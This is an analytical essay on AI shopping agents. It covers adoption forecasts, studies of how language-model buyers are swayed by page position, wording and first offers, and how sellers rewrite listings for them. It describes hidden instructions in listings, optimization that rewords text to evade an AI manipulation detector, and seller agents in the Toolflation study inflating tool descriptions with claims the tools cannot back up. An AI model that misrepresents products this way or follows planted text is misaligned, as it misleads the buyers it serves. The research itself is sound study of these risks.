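| Starting point | Share in 2026 | Rise needed to reach 10% | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manic, share of orders | 0.016% | 615-fold | 5.0 times |
| Stripe, share of spending | 0.05% | 200-fold | 3.8 times |
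| Bain, share of spending worldwide | 0.2% | 50-fold | 2.7 times |
| EMARKETER, "AI-driven" sales | 3% | 3.3-fold | 1.4 times |

If Stripe's share is too low by a factor of four, the growth needed falls only from 3.8-fold to 2.7-fold a year. Changing the definition, as in the last row, makes far more difference. Reaching Bain's upper figure of 25%, read just as strictly, would take 4.7-fold growth a year from Stripe's starting point.

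For comparison, Adobe's figures show that AI traffic on Cyber Monday 2026 was 14.7 times its 2024 level, which is average growth of 3.8-fold a year, the same as the rate required. But growth slowed from about 7.7-fold in the first year to 1.9-fold in the second, and AI assistants still bring in less than 1% of visits.

Growth in new products usually slows as they spread. If agent buying follows this pattern, it has to much more than quadruple in the first year to reach 10% of online sales by 2030. For example, it could grow 20-fold, then 5-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold. Agents would then have 1% of online sales at Thanksgiving 2027, compared with 0.19% if their share grew steadily by 3.8 times a year. A share of 0.19% next year would therefore match the steady-growth calculation but would probably be a bad sign for the forecast.

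Oteh thinks agents could make 10% of holiday purchases as early as 2027. Their share would have to rise 200-fold in one year, from 0.05%. Forter recently measured a 197-fold rise in a year, but by the estimate above, that was from about a hundred orders to some tens of thousands. Another rise of that size would require tens of millions of people to change how they shop.

### Too new, or not wanted?

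Ernie Tedeschi, who heads economic research at Stripe, points out that the technology is three months old and that its users seem to like it and come back. Stripe's figures partly support him. Agent spending on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the Friday before, with 71% more purchases and 49% more users. The average user therefore made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. Over the whole weekend, 41% of users were new, so most had bought through an agent before.

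Black Friday raises everyone's spending, so comparing it with an ordinary Friday overstates the growth of any way of shopping. Spending on Cyber Monday, for example, was 65% higher than on the previous Monday. Agent spending in mid-November, before the main sales, is better evidence of growth. It was already about 80 times its September 1 level.

Landymore quotes two pessimists with different complaints. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, calls the growth disappointing. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, doubts that shopping is a problem that needs solving, since people enjoy it. His objection seems right for clothes and presents but weak for dishwasher tablets. Bain likewise expects household essentials to shift to agents before clothes and travel. If MacDonald and Bain are both right, agents could take over many dull purchases but never the rest,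 and their share of online retail would depend largely on how much of it is dull.

Another possibility is that people would like to delegate, but the agents aren't good enough yet. In a test that Wahba describes, Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether the TV had to work with a games console.

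If all the other 43% were mistakes that Ana would have caught, then under the break-even rule she should delegate only where a mistake costs less than $2.33, down from $50 at a 2% error rate. That overstates the problem, because a trip that ends with no purchase wastes little money, and groceries are easier to specify than a laptop. Still, at error rates near this one, reluctance to delegate larger purchases is good judgment, not just a habit people will outgrow. That reluctance should fade as agents improve, and AI models have been improving quickly. This is the best reason to think that the low figures of 2026 are a poor guide to 2030.

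### The precedent of voice shopping

Forecasters have been wrong about a new way of shopping before. In early 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that Americans' purchases through smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022. Purchases would have had to multiply by about 2.1 each year, much less than the 3.8 that agents would need.

Voice shopping on Alexa went badly. The Information reported in August 2018 that only about 2% of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who had did not try again. Amazon disputed the figures. But in late 2022 Business Insider reported that people mostly used Alexa for simple requests such as music and the weather, and that Alexa's division was on course to lose about $10 billion that year.

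Manic (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping*, argues that comparing agentic commerce to voice shopping is misleading because voice shopping only changed how buyers entered their orders, while an agent buys without their involvement. The argument has considerable merit. A speaker that reads out one or two products makes most goods harder to compare, while an agent that checks ten shops makes them easier to compare. But buyers are still involved in each purchase as long as Muse and dots ask them to approve every order. With both voice shopping and agents, forecasters also mistakenly treated owning a device or using a chatbot as a step toward buying through it.

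Shopping by phone is a more encouraging precedent than voice shopping, which failed. By IBM's count, mobile devices' share of online sales on Cyber Monday rose from 2.3% in 2010 to 22% in 2014. Adobe now puts their share at 59%. So a new way of shopping can grow from about 2% to a fifth of the market in the time the 2030 forecasts allow. But agents are starting with about 1/45 of the share that phones had in 2010.

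Voice shopping failed because people tried it once and stopped. Tedeschi's remark that users "seem to be coming back" is therefore more encouraging than any of the growth multiples, though it would be more convincing with a figure for how many of the people who first bought through an agent in September were still doing so in December.

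## How do AI buyers choose among the offers they see?

Two agents given the same instruction and the same page of coffees will often buy different bags. To study how agents choose, researchers build artificial shops where they control every price, rating and label, and where sellers don't react to the agents. Most of this work used models from 2025, which their makers have since replaced, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the main experiments on models from late 2026. The exact figures are therefore only a rough guide to how agents like Muse and dots choose.

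### Finding the best of eight

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested agents in a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Each page shows eight products from one category in two rows of four. The products are copied from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and a prompt to buy whatever would suit a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. It can't open a product's own page, so it sees only what is in the screenshot.

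The first tasks had one right answer, such as buying the only pink stapler or staying under $25. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on color, 3.8% of the time.

The researchers then made all eight products identical, except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. An agent choosing at random would fail this test 87.5% of the time. The actual failure rates were:

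| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models were much better at spotting a low price, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better rating four times as often as its predecessor. Some agents hadn't noticed the difference. Others noticed it but dismissed it, for instance as a display error, or said they preferred the "standard" price. Most of these mistakes cost little. Missing a 1% discount on an $8 bag of coffee costs Ana eight cents.

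### What a place in the top row is worth

Products in a real shop differ in many ways at once, and usually no single product is the right choice. To measure how much each feature counts, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. The top row sold more, and since the positions were random, the difference can't be due to better products.

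They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. Each product j gets a score U, which adds up the points for its position, labels, price and so on. Its chance of being the one the agent buys is

P(j) = exp(U_j) ÷ Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.22 points. Price enters the score as −1.62 × ln(price). To turn the position effect into an equivalent price cut, we look for the price change that would also add 1.22 points:

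−1.62 × ln(new price ÷ old price) = 1.22, so new price ÷ old price = exp(−1.22 ÷ 1.62) ≈ 0.47

A seller would have to cut a product's price by 53% for it to sell as well in the bottom row as in the top row. The equivalent cut is 48% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models have a position bias, meaning that a product's position affects whether they choose it.

The 53% figure is a rough extrapolation, because about two-thirds of the random prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original, so a price cut of half is mostly outside the range the experiment tested. The figure also applies only to products that differ. When the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 found a 1% discount 99.5% of the time, which would be very unlikely if a place in the top row outweighed a 53% price cut. Position seems to matter mainly when the agent has to compare different products and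 none is clearly best.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models such as GPT-4o a choice between two products with the same price, rating and specifications. They then added a sentence like "Recommended by audio experts" to one and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. With the strongest sentences, that price was about 13–22% higher than the other product's. In ACES, where the products differed, sellers could charge 65–138% more for a product with the "Overall Pick" label without losing sales. The two studies used different endorsements, but the gap is large enough to suggest that endorsements matter less when the agent can compare prices directly.

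Buecheler and colleagues also found that agents choose the option shown first too often, and that an experiment can easily miss this. If an agent always takes the first of two products, and each product is shown first half the time, each gets 50% of the sales and the agent appears indifferent.

Position bias persists without screenshots. When Allouah and colleagues sent the same products as a plain text list, as an API would, Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product in first place as the same product in last place. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Adding that the user was price sensitive worked much better. By the same calculation as before, it reduced the top row's advantage to the equivalent of a 10% price cut for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 6% cut for GPT-4.1, and it made the top row a slight disadvantage for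 Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling her agent what she cares about would therefore help Ana more than warning it about its biases.

### Ratings, labels and prices

The ACES estimates can also be expressed as changes in a product's chance of selling. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the chance becomes:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
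|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Agents respond to price about as strongly as human shoppers do, according to the estimates that Allouah and colleagues cite. But when agents aren't told to save money, raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star increases its sales more than a 10% discount does. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowers sales if the product's position stays the same, though a seller who pays for an ad usually gets a better position too.

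### Are people less biased?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models and gave the same choices to 30 people, a human comparison that ACES lacked. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The two products were similar in price and rating, so neither choice was an obvious mistake.

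A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 62 percentage points for GPT-5 and 47 for Claude Sonnet 4. For people, it added 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A lower price added 25 points for GPT-5 and 9 for people. When the ratings were equal, the lower price added 76 points for GPT-5. A line such as "This product is a best seller!" or the offer of a free second item shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37 points on average and people's by 10.

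Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased. That conclusion seems too harsh for ratings and prices, since someone who has stated no preference might well want the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products. The people in the study may have been choosing by personal taste, which would look like insensitivity to price.

Order effects are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, chose the product it viewed first about 90 percentage points more often than the second. When ratings were equal, most models leaned toward the second product. More capable models were not always less affected by order. GPT-5 showed no significant order effect when ratings were equal, but Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the second product by 47 percentage points when both price and rating were the same.

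The more worrying difference from people may be that agents give little weight to the size of an advantage. A small price gap was enough to sway them, and doubling the price of one product added only modestly to the effect. When the prompt said the user was on a tight budget, price dominated and ratings lost most of their influence. In ACES, the instruction about price sensitivity also cut the weight Claude Sonnet 4 gave to ratings by more than half. So an agent that Ana has told to save money could buy much worse coffee to save ten cents, unless she also tells it how good the coffee has to be.

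### Comparing offers or taking the first one

Ana's agent can find the $6.50 bag of coffee only if it checks a second shop. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents make such comparisons in a simulated market where customers' agents exchange messages with businesses' agents. Each customer's agent had to look for a restaurant or building contractor that met a list of requirements at the lowest price. The agent searched, asked businesses for offers and paid for one.

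The models took the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 took it least often, but still chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. If the $8 coffee shop replied before the $6.50 one, an agent using one of these models would probably pay $8.

Position in the search results, by contrast, hardly mattered to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, although two of them showed a clear position bias in ACES. Perhaps the order in which offers arrived affected their choices instead, as the order on the page did in ACES.

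Taking the first offer can hurt customers when offers differ. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total consumer surplus fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents given a longer list contact more unsuitable businesses, then accept a poor offer because it comes early. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, with no clear benefit.

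However, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three best matches. The tendency to take the first offer looks fixable, because a shopping service could use ordinary code to hold back payment until several offers arrive.

### Agents that traded for real people

Agents in ACES are prompted to look for something that suits a typical person. An agent acting for a real person has to work out what that person wants. Anthropic tested this in *Project Deal*, where 69 employees each got $100 and an interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded snowboards, a folding bicycle and other belongings with each other. No person approved any deal while the agents were trading, so these were delegated purchases. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the models were Claude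 Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and that 46% of the participants would pay for such a service.

People can be satisfied with a purchase without knowing what else they could have had, so Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also compared agents' rankings of the options with those of the people they represented. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to swap the book for another. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs of books.

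Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten books, the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Books are probably a hard case, because an agent would learn far more about Ana's taste in coffee from her past orders than it learns about someone's taste in novels from five minutes of chat.

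### Why one shared bias moves a market

Human shoppers make plenty of mistakes too. One buys the familiar packet, another misreads the price per ounce, and a third takes whatever is closest. Across a million shoppers, mistakes like these largely cancel out. If each buyer's error has a typical size of σ, and the correlation between any two buyers' errors is ρ, then the variance of the average error across n buyers is

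σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

With a million independent buyers, ρ is 0 and the average error is typically a thousandth of σ. If a million buyers all use one model that errs the same way every time, ρ is 1 and the average error is as large as a single buyer's. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves an average error of a tenth of σ, a hundred times as large as with independent buyers.

People's errors aren't fully independent either. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) summarizes research that found shoppers look more at the center of a display and at the middle shelves. But millions of agents can run on the same few models.

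Suppose a shop shows eight equally good products in the same order to everyone. Without position bias, each would get 12.5% of sales. The ACES estimates imply these shares instead:

| Place on the page | All buyers use Claude Sonnet 4 | All use GPT-4.1 | All use Gemini 2.5 Flash | A third use each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
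| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% | 7% |

If all the buyers are Claude Sonnet 4 or all are GPT-4.1, a product in the best position on the page sells eight or nine times as much as it would in the worst. With an equal mix of the two, it sells about three and a half times as much. The models favor different columns, so those biases partly cancel out, but both favor the top row, so that bias remains. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation built on the ACES results, assumes that all three of its models make 77% of their choices from the top half of the page. That figure is right for Claude Sonnet 4, but Gemini 2.5 Flash makes only 59% of its choices there, so the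 simulated agents are more alike than the real ones.

A shop can counter position bias by shuffling the products for each visitor, but shuffling doesn't change which products a model prefers. Allouah and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffled pages per category to see what market shares each model would produce. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands made no sales. Human buyers want different things from a watch, so many different watches can sell, but agents that know little about their users apply the same "typical" taste to all of them.

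Models from the same company may also share errors. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The effect was 43.5 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 in its GPT-5.6 Sol, but the study found no detectable effect in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The study didn't test shopping, but it suggests that buyers who use different models from the same company can still make the same mistakes.

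When many agents share a model, an update can also change all their choices at once. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The products stayed the same, but the Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine lost nearly 26. The preview version had slightly favored products in the bottom row, while the final version favored those in the top row. Agents currently account for about 0.05% of online spending, so a 25-point swing would change a product's share of all online sales by about a hundredth of a point. If agents did 10% of the buying and all used that model, the same update would reduce the product's share by 2.5 points, and its maker might not know the reason.

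## Do AI buyers invite new kinds of manipulation by sellers?

A seller whose customers send agents has a reason to write its product pages for agents. The trade calls this generative engine optimization, which means rewriting product or web text so that AI systems rank or recommend it more often. The term covers practices with very different effects on buyers:

- Giving clearer facts. A coffee seller states the weight, roast date and grind, so that Ana's agent can tell whether the bag is what she asked for.
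- Adding persuasive cues. The seller calls it "a world-class coffee", which contains no information but may still sway the agent.
- Hiding instructions. The seller plants text that the agent may treat as a command, usually where the shopper won't see it.

Clearer facts generally help buyers, and hidden instructions are plainly an attack. Persuasive cues are harder to judge because many carry a little information. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers", if true, is some evidence that a product is decent, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. It is more useful to measure how much extra the agent will pay because of the cue.

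### What one sentence is worth

Buecheler and colleagues measured the influence of such sentences in money by raising prices, in 113,472 trials with seven models. They call the premium at which an agent's choices are evenly split the cue's price-equivalent. For headphones that cost $130, GPT-4o chose the listing with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials at equal prices. Its choices were evenly split when that listing cost 12.9% more, or about $147, so the sentence was worth about $17 per sale to the seller.

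Counting choices at equal prices would miss most of this. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices when prices were equal, which makes it look almost as strong. But its price-equivalent was only 1.6%, or $2. These are the figures for headphones on three of the models:

| Sentence added to one listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
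| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of manipulation, since both sentences state the same return rate, yet GPT-4o accepted a 22% higher price when the wording was cheerful. It responded more sensibly to expert recommendations, accepting only a 1.9% higher price for a coffee machine recommended by audio experts.

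In a simple model of choice, the price-equivalent is the cue's effect on the choice divided by the agent's sensitivity to price, so a high figure can mean that an agent is easily swayed or that it ignores prices. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing the best seller at more than twice the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time. Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect how strongly it reacts to price. The percentages are also rough, because each category had only six pairs of products, and the price-equivalent of the same best-seller sentence ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair.

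### Which rewrites win

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting a product's listing changes its rank among differing products, a harder task for a seller than swaying a choice between identical ones. They took 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. An AI rewrote one of the ten, and the researchers used a test set of 2,000 requests to measure how far that listing moved when other models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked them all.

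The simplest approach was to ask a chatbot to make the product description rank higher. The product rose by about 0.6 places on average when GPT-5 or Claude wrote the description, but fell by 0.4 when GPT-4o-mini did. Most of the popular advice lowered a product's rank. An advertising style, for example, lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the model doing the ranking.

The researchers also used software to improve fifteen rewriting instructions by trial and error. The resulting instructions gave much the same advice: use the words buyers are likely to use, make the text easy to scan and keep the facts accurate. None of them moved listings up by more than 0.7 places on any ranking model. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that most rewriting methods are largely ineffective and that moving a listing earlier in what the model reads helps far more.

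In E-GEO, a simple defense made plain, factual writing rank higher than hype. The researchers instructed the ranking models to mark down manipulative descriptions and list the questionable ones. The models flagged every listing stuffed with superlatives, and GPT-5 moved such listings down by about four places. The researchers also had software search for wording that would rank well without being flagged, and it replaced the superlatives with careful, factual-sounding prose. GPT-5 ranked products with this new wording half a place higher than with the original, and the models flagged fewer than 8% of the new listings.

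Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this defense, sellers gain by improving content rather than by manipulating. But this finding doesn't show that the defense rewards honesty.

 A model that reads only the listing can't check whether a soberly worded claim is true.

### Praise against fitness for the job

Agents that buy from other programs often choose from a registry, a public directory where each provider describes its own tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, showed two small OpenAI models pairs of these descriptions and asked them to pick a tool for a task. Adding four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points, for example from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped only about as much as a single superlative.

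Praise never led either model to a tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. But when the praised tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, GPT-5.4-nano picked it 51% of the time, up from 16% without praise. With a 300 MB file to store, it chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials. The larger GPT-5.4-mini made this kind of mistake in 21% of trials.

Showing the limits as separate data fields, with no sales text beside them, raised nano's share of correct picks from 49% to 88%. Warning the agent about commercial partners worked much less well. In an exploratory test, the warning changed the behavior of only one of five models.

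### When agents write the descriptions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when sellers use agents too. They took ten real tools that fetch data from Amazon and ten that do so from Instagram, and first tested which could answer each of 360 questions per site. A seller agent then rewrote each tool's description before each of 19 rounds. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty. The buyers, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

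All five seller models came to advertise more data in their tool descriptions, including data the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, this did buyers little harm. Buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points lower, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets because detailed descriptions helped buyers identify capable tools. However, the best tool often lost customers to other capable tools.

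Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more. About half the claims in its descriptions were missing from the sample output it had seen, and its sellers copied whichever descriptions were winning. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time. Their success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returns made the inflation mild again. But the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

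The experiment also ended each purchase after one choice, whereas a real agent could notice an empty answer and try another tool. If each try had a 30% chance of success, the agent would need 3.3 tries on average, compared with 1.1 if the chance were 89%. At one cent a request, the inflation would add about two cents to the cost of each answer. That loss is minor for data but would be far worse for non-refundable train tickets.

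### Why sellers optimize even if none of them gains

Suppose two sellers with equally good coffee compete for 100 orders, each worth $1 in profit, and adding praise costs $10. Wang estimates that the full set of praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by about 10 with GPT-5.4-mini. If the same held for coffee, a seller who was alone in using praise would get 10 ÷ 11 of the orders, or 91:

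| | B writes plainly | B adds praise |
|---|---|---|
| A writes plainly | A earns $50, B earns $50 | A earns $9, B earns $81 |
| A adds praise | A earns $81, B earns $9 | A earns $40, B earns $40 |

A earns $31 more by adding praise whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. So both add it, the orders split evenly again, and each seller earns $10 less than if neither had added it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It persists as long as praise costs less than $41, and an AI can write praise for a few cents.

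In experiments with several optimizing sellers, Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain shrinks as more sellers adopt a method. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which tested search answers, methods that rely on a single rewriting strategy did worse than the unoptimized baseline once 80% of competitors were optimizing. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore argues that tests with one optimizing seller can't predict what happens when all sellers optimize. That caution applies to the $17 sentence and to the gains in E-GEO.

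Sellers can state facts more clearly without creating this dilemma. If A's page says "ground for espresso" and B's says "ground for filter", agents can send each customer to the right bag, and both sellers may get fewer returns.

### When the marketplace exploits the same biases

Sellers write the listings, but a marketplace decides their order. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what earns them the most. Sellers choose how aggressively to optimize their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. The platform chooses how far bids, as opposed to quality, determine the ranking, and which product gets a badge. The agent gives each product a score:

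U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + effects of position, badges and persuasion

A higher score makes a purchase more likely, as in the model fitted to the ACES results. When the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates, consumer surplus averages 0.303. It falls by 37%, to 0.191, when the platform and the sellers both learn, even though they never communicate. Surplus falls by 27% when only the platform learns, but rises by almost 10% when only the sellers learn, because sellers of better products earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions.

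The size of the harm depends heavily on the assumed biases. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, while the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. The formula gives them scores that differ by only 0.054, while first place on the page adds 1.30, or 24 times as much. Replacing the worst product with the best would raise a 10% chance of being chosen to 10.5%, whereas in ACES a rating a tenth of a star higher raised it to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

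An agent with this formula and no biases would choose almost at random, giving consumers a surplus of about 0.14. That is less than the 0.191 they get when the platform and sellers exploit a biased agent. The starting figure of 0.303 is high because the platform puts the best product first and the agent's position bias favors whatever is listed first. The 37% is therefore the share of surplus that consumers lose when a helpful platform turns unhelpful, if their agents barely respond to quality or price.

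The figure varies considerably in the paper's own checks. Harm falls to 16% if the agent gives quality three times the weight, to 12% if every bias is set at 0.30, and to 14% if the platform also earns a 10% commission on sales, which the main version leaves out. It disappears if there are no biases. The more durable finding is that sellers' optimization kept helping consumers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, so a marketplace's ranking rule may matter more than its sellers' wording.

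### Detection, and what it misses

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for persuasive listings, and the company TopCited already uses this detector. An AI judge scores each text on appeals to authority, popularity claims, urgency, attacks on rivals and stories that lead to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance. The system moves suspicious listings to the bottom and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

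The researchers tested the detector on 1,152 texts that software had optimized to push a product or web page up a ranking. One, a fake customer review, had moved a car hose from tenth place to first. The detector caught 89.6% of the texts written as step-by-step arguments and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It did much worse on web pages than on products, catching only 50% of the arguments that promoted web pages.

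Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, most of the sellers the detector demotes could be innocent. If 1% of a marketplace's million listings were manipulative, the detector would catch about 9,300 of those 10,000 and flag about 11,900 honest ones.

It also misses quieter forms of dishonesty:

| Rewrite of an Amazon listing | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Added citations | 13% |
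| Added statistics | 3% |
| Confident tone | 2% |
| Keyword stuffing | 2% |

These rewrites improved a product's rank in only about 13% of cases. But the detector is hardly more likely to flag a listing with an invented statistic than an honest one. Paying more attention to tone won't fix that, because someone has to check the statistic itself.

### Verified data, reputation and better models

A marketplace can check some claims itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that registries publish what each tool actually returned when it ran. For coffee, a marketplace could verify the weight and the organic certificate, but not whether Ana will like the taste. Data fields like Wang's help only if someone verifies their contents, because sellers can lie in those too. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) adds a reward to the usual penalties. In its simulations, giving more exposure to facts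 that the source supports produced more substantial rewrites and better answers.

Reputation works best for things people buy repeatedly. Ana's agent can remember that one seller's coffee arrived stale and avoid that seller next week. People rarely buy sofas, so for those it would need other buyers' reviews, which sellers have a reason to fake. Toolflation hid sellers' names and past performance from buyers, so it probably overstates how long a useless tool could keep winning customers.

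Better models are a less certain remedy. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the manipulative listings in E-GEO. But best-seller claims and expert recommendations offset a larger price difference for GPT-4o than for the smaller GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o was more sensitive to price. The buyers in Toolflation ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both far more capable than the models in most shopping experiments, but they still ended up choosing almost at random because the descriptions were identical and gave them no basis for comparison.

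### What a final human look would catch

Sellers already use fake countdowns, paid reviews and pre-ticked boxes on people. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested such dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, on agents and 200 people. The patterns worked on agents over 70% of the time, compared with 31–33% for people, and were more effective on larger models and those that reasoned more. But claiming that stock is low, a standard way to hurry human shoppers, had almost no effect on GPT-4o and made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose the product.

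The bigger change is that a seller can privately test thousands of wordings on the model its customers use, then show the most effective one to all of those customers' agents. Testing a slogan on thousands of people is slower and more expensive, and people's reactions vary more.

How much protection Ana loses by letting her agent buy without approval depends on the trick. An approval screen shows her the items and the total, so she would notice a subscription she didn't ask for. She probably wouldn't notice that her agent paid $147 for headphones because of one sentence, since the screen doesn't show the $130 pair. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) found that human oversight helped avoid dark patterns, but it also narrowed people's attention and took mental effort.

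Delegation also removes a restraint on what sellers write. Yu and colleagues assume that manipulative sellers prefer natural-sounding text because shoppers read the listing as well as the AI agent. If nobody reads the listing before the agent pays, a seller can write it only to influence the model, even if the text would sound unnatural to a person.

For small purchases, a seller can profit from overcharges that aren't worth catching one at a time. A 12.9% premium on Ana's $8 coffee is $1.03, and the five-minute check needed to detect it takes $1 of her time, so checking every order would gain her almost nothing. But if she checks once and removes that seller from her agent's list, she saves $1.03 every week from then on. Checking occasionally is therefore worth far more to her than checking every order.

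## Will agent buyers push prices down?

The usual reason to expect lower prices from AI buyers is that they compare more offers than people do, so a seller that charges too much loses more customers. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) provides the model behind this argument. It attributes shops' frequent price changes to a mix of two kinds of customer. Some know every shop's price and buy from the cheapest. Others pick a shop at random and buy there unless the price is more than the item is worth to them.

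### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

In the simplest version, two sellers supply the same headphones at zero cost, and each of 100 buyers values them at v = $100. A share m of the buyers have agents that compare both prices. The rest split evenly between the two sellers without comparing. If m is 0.2, there are 20 comparers, and each seller has 40 customers who see only its own price. The average price then follows in five steps:

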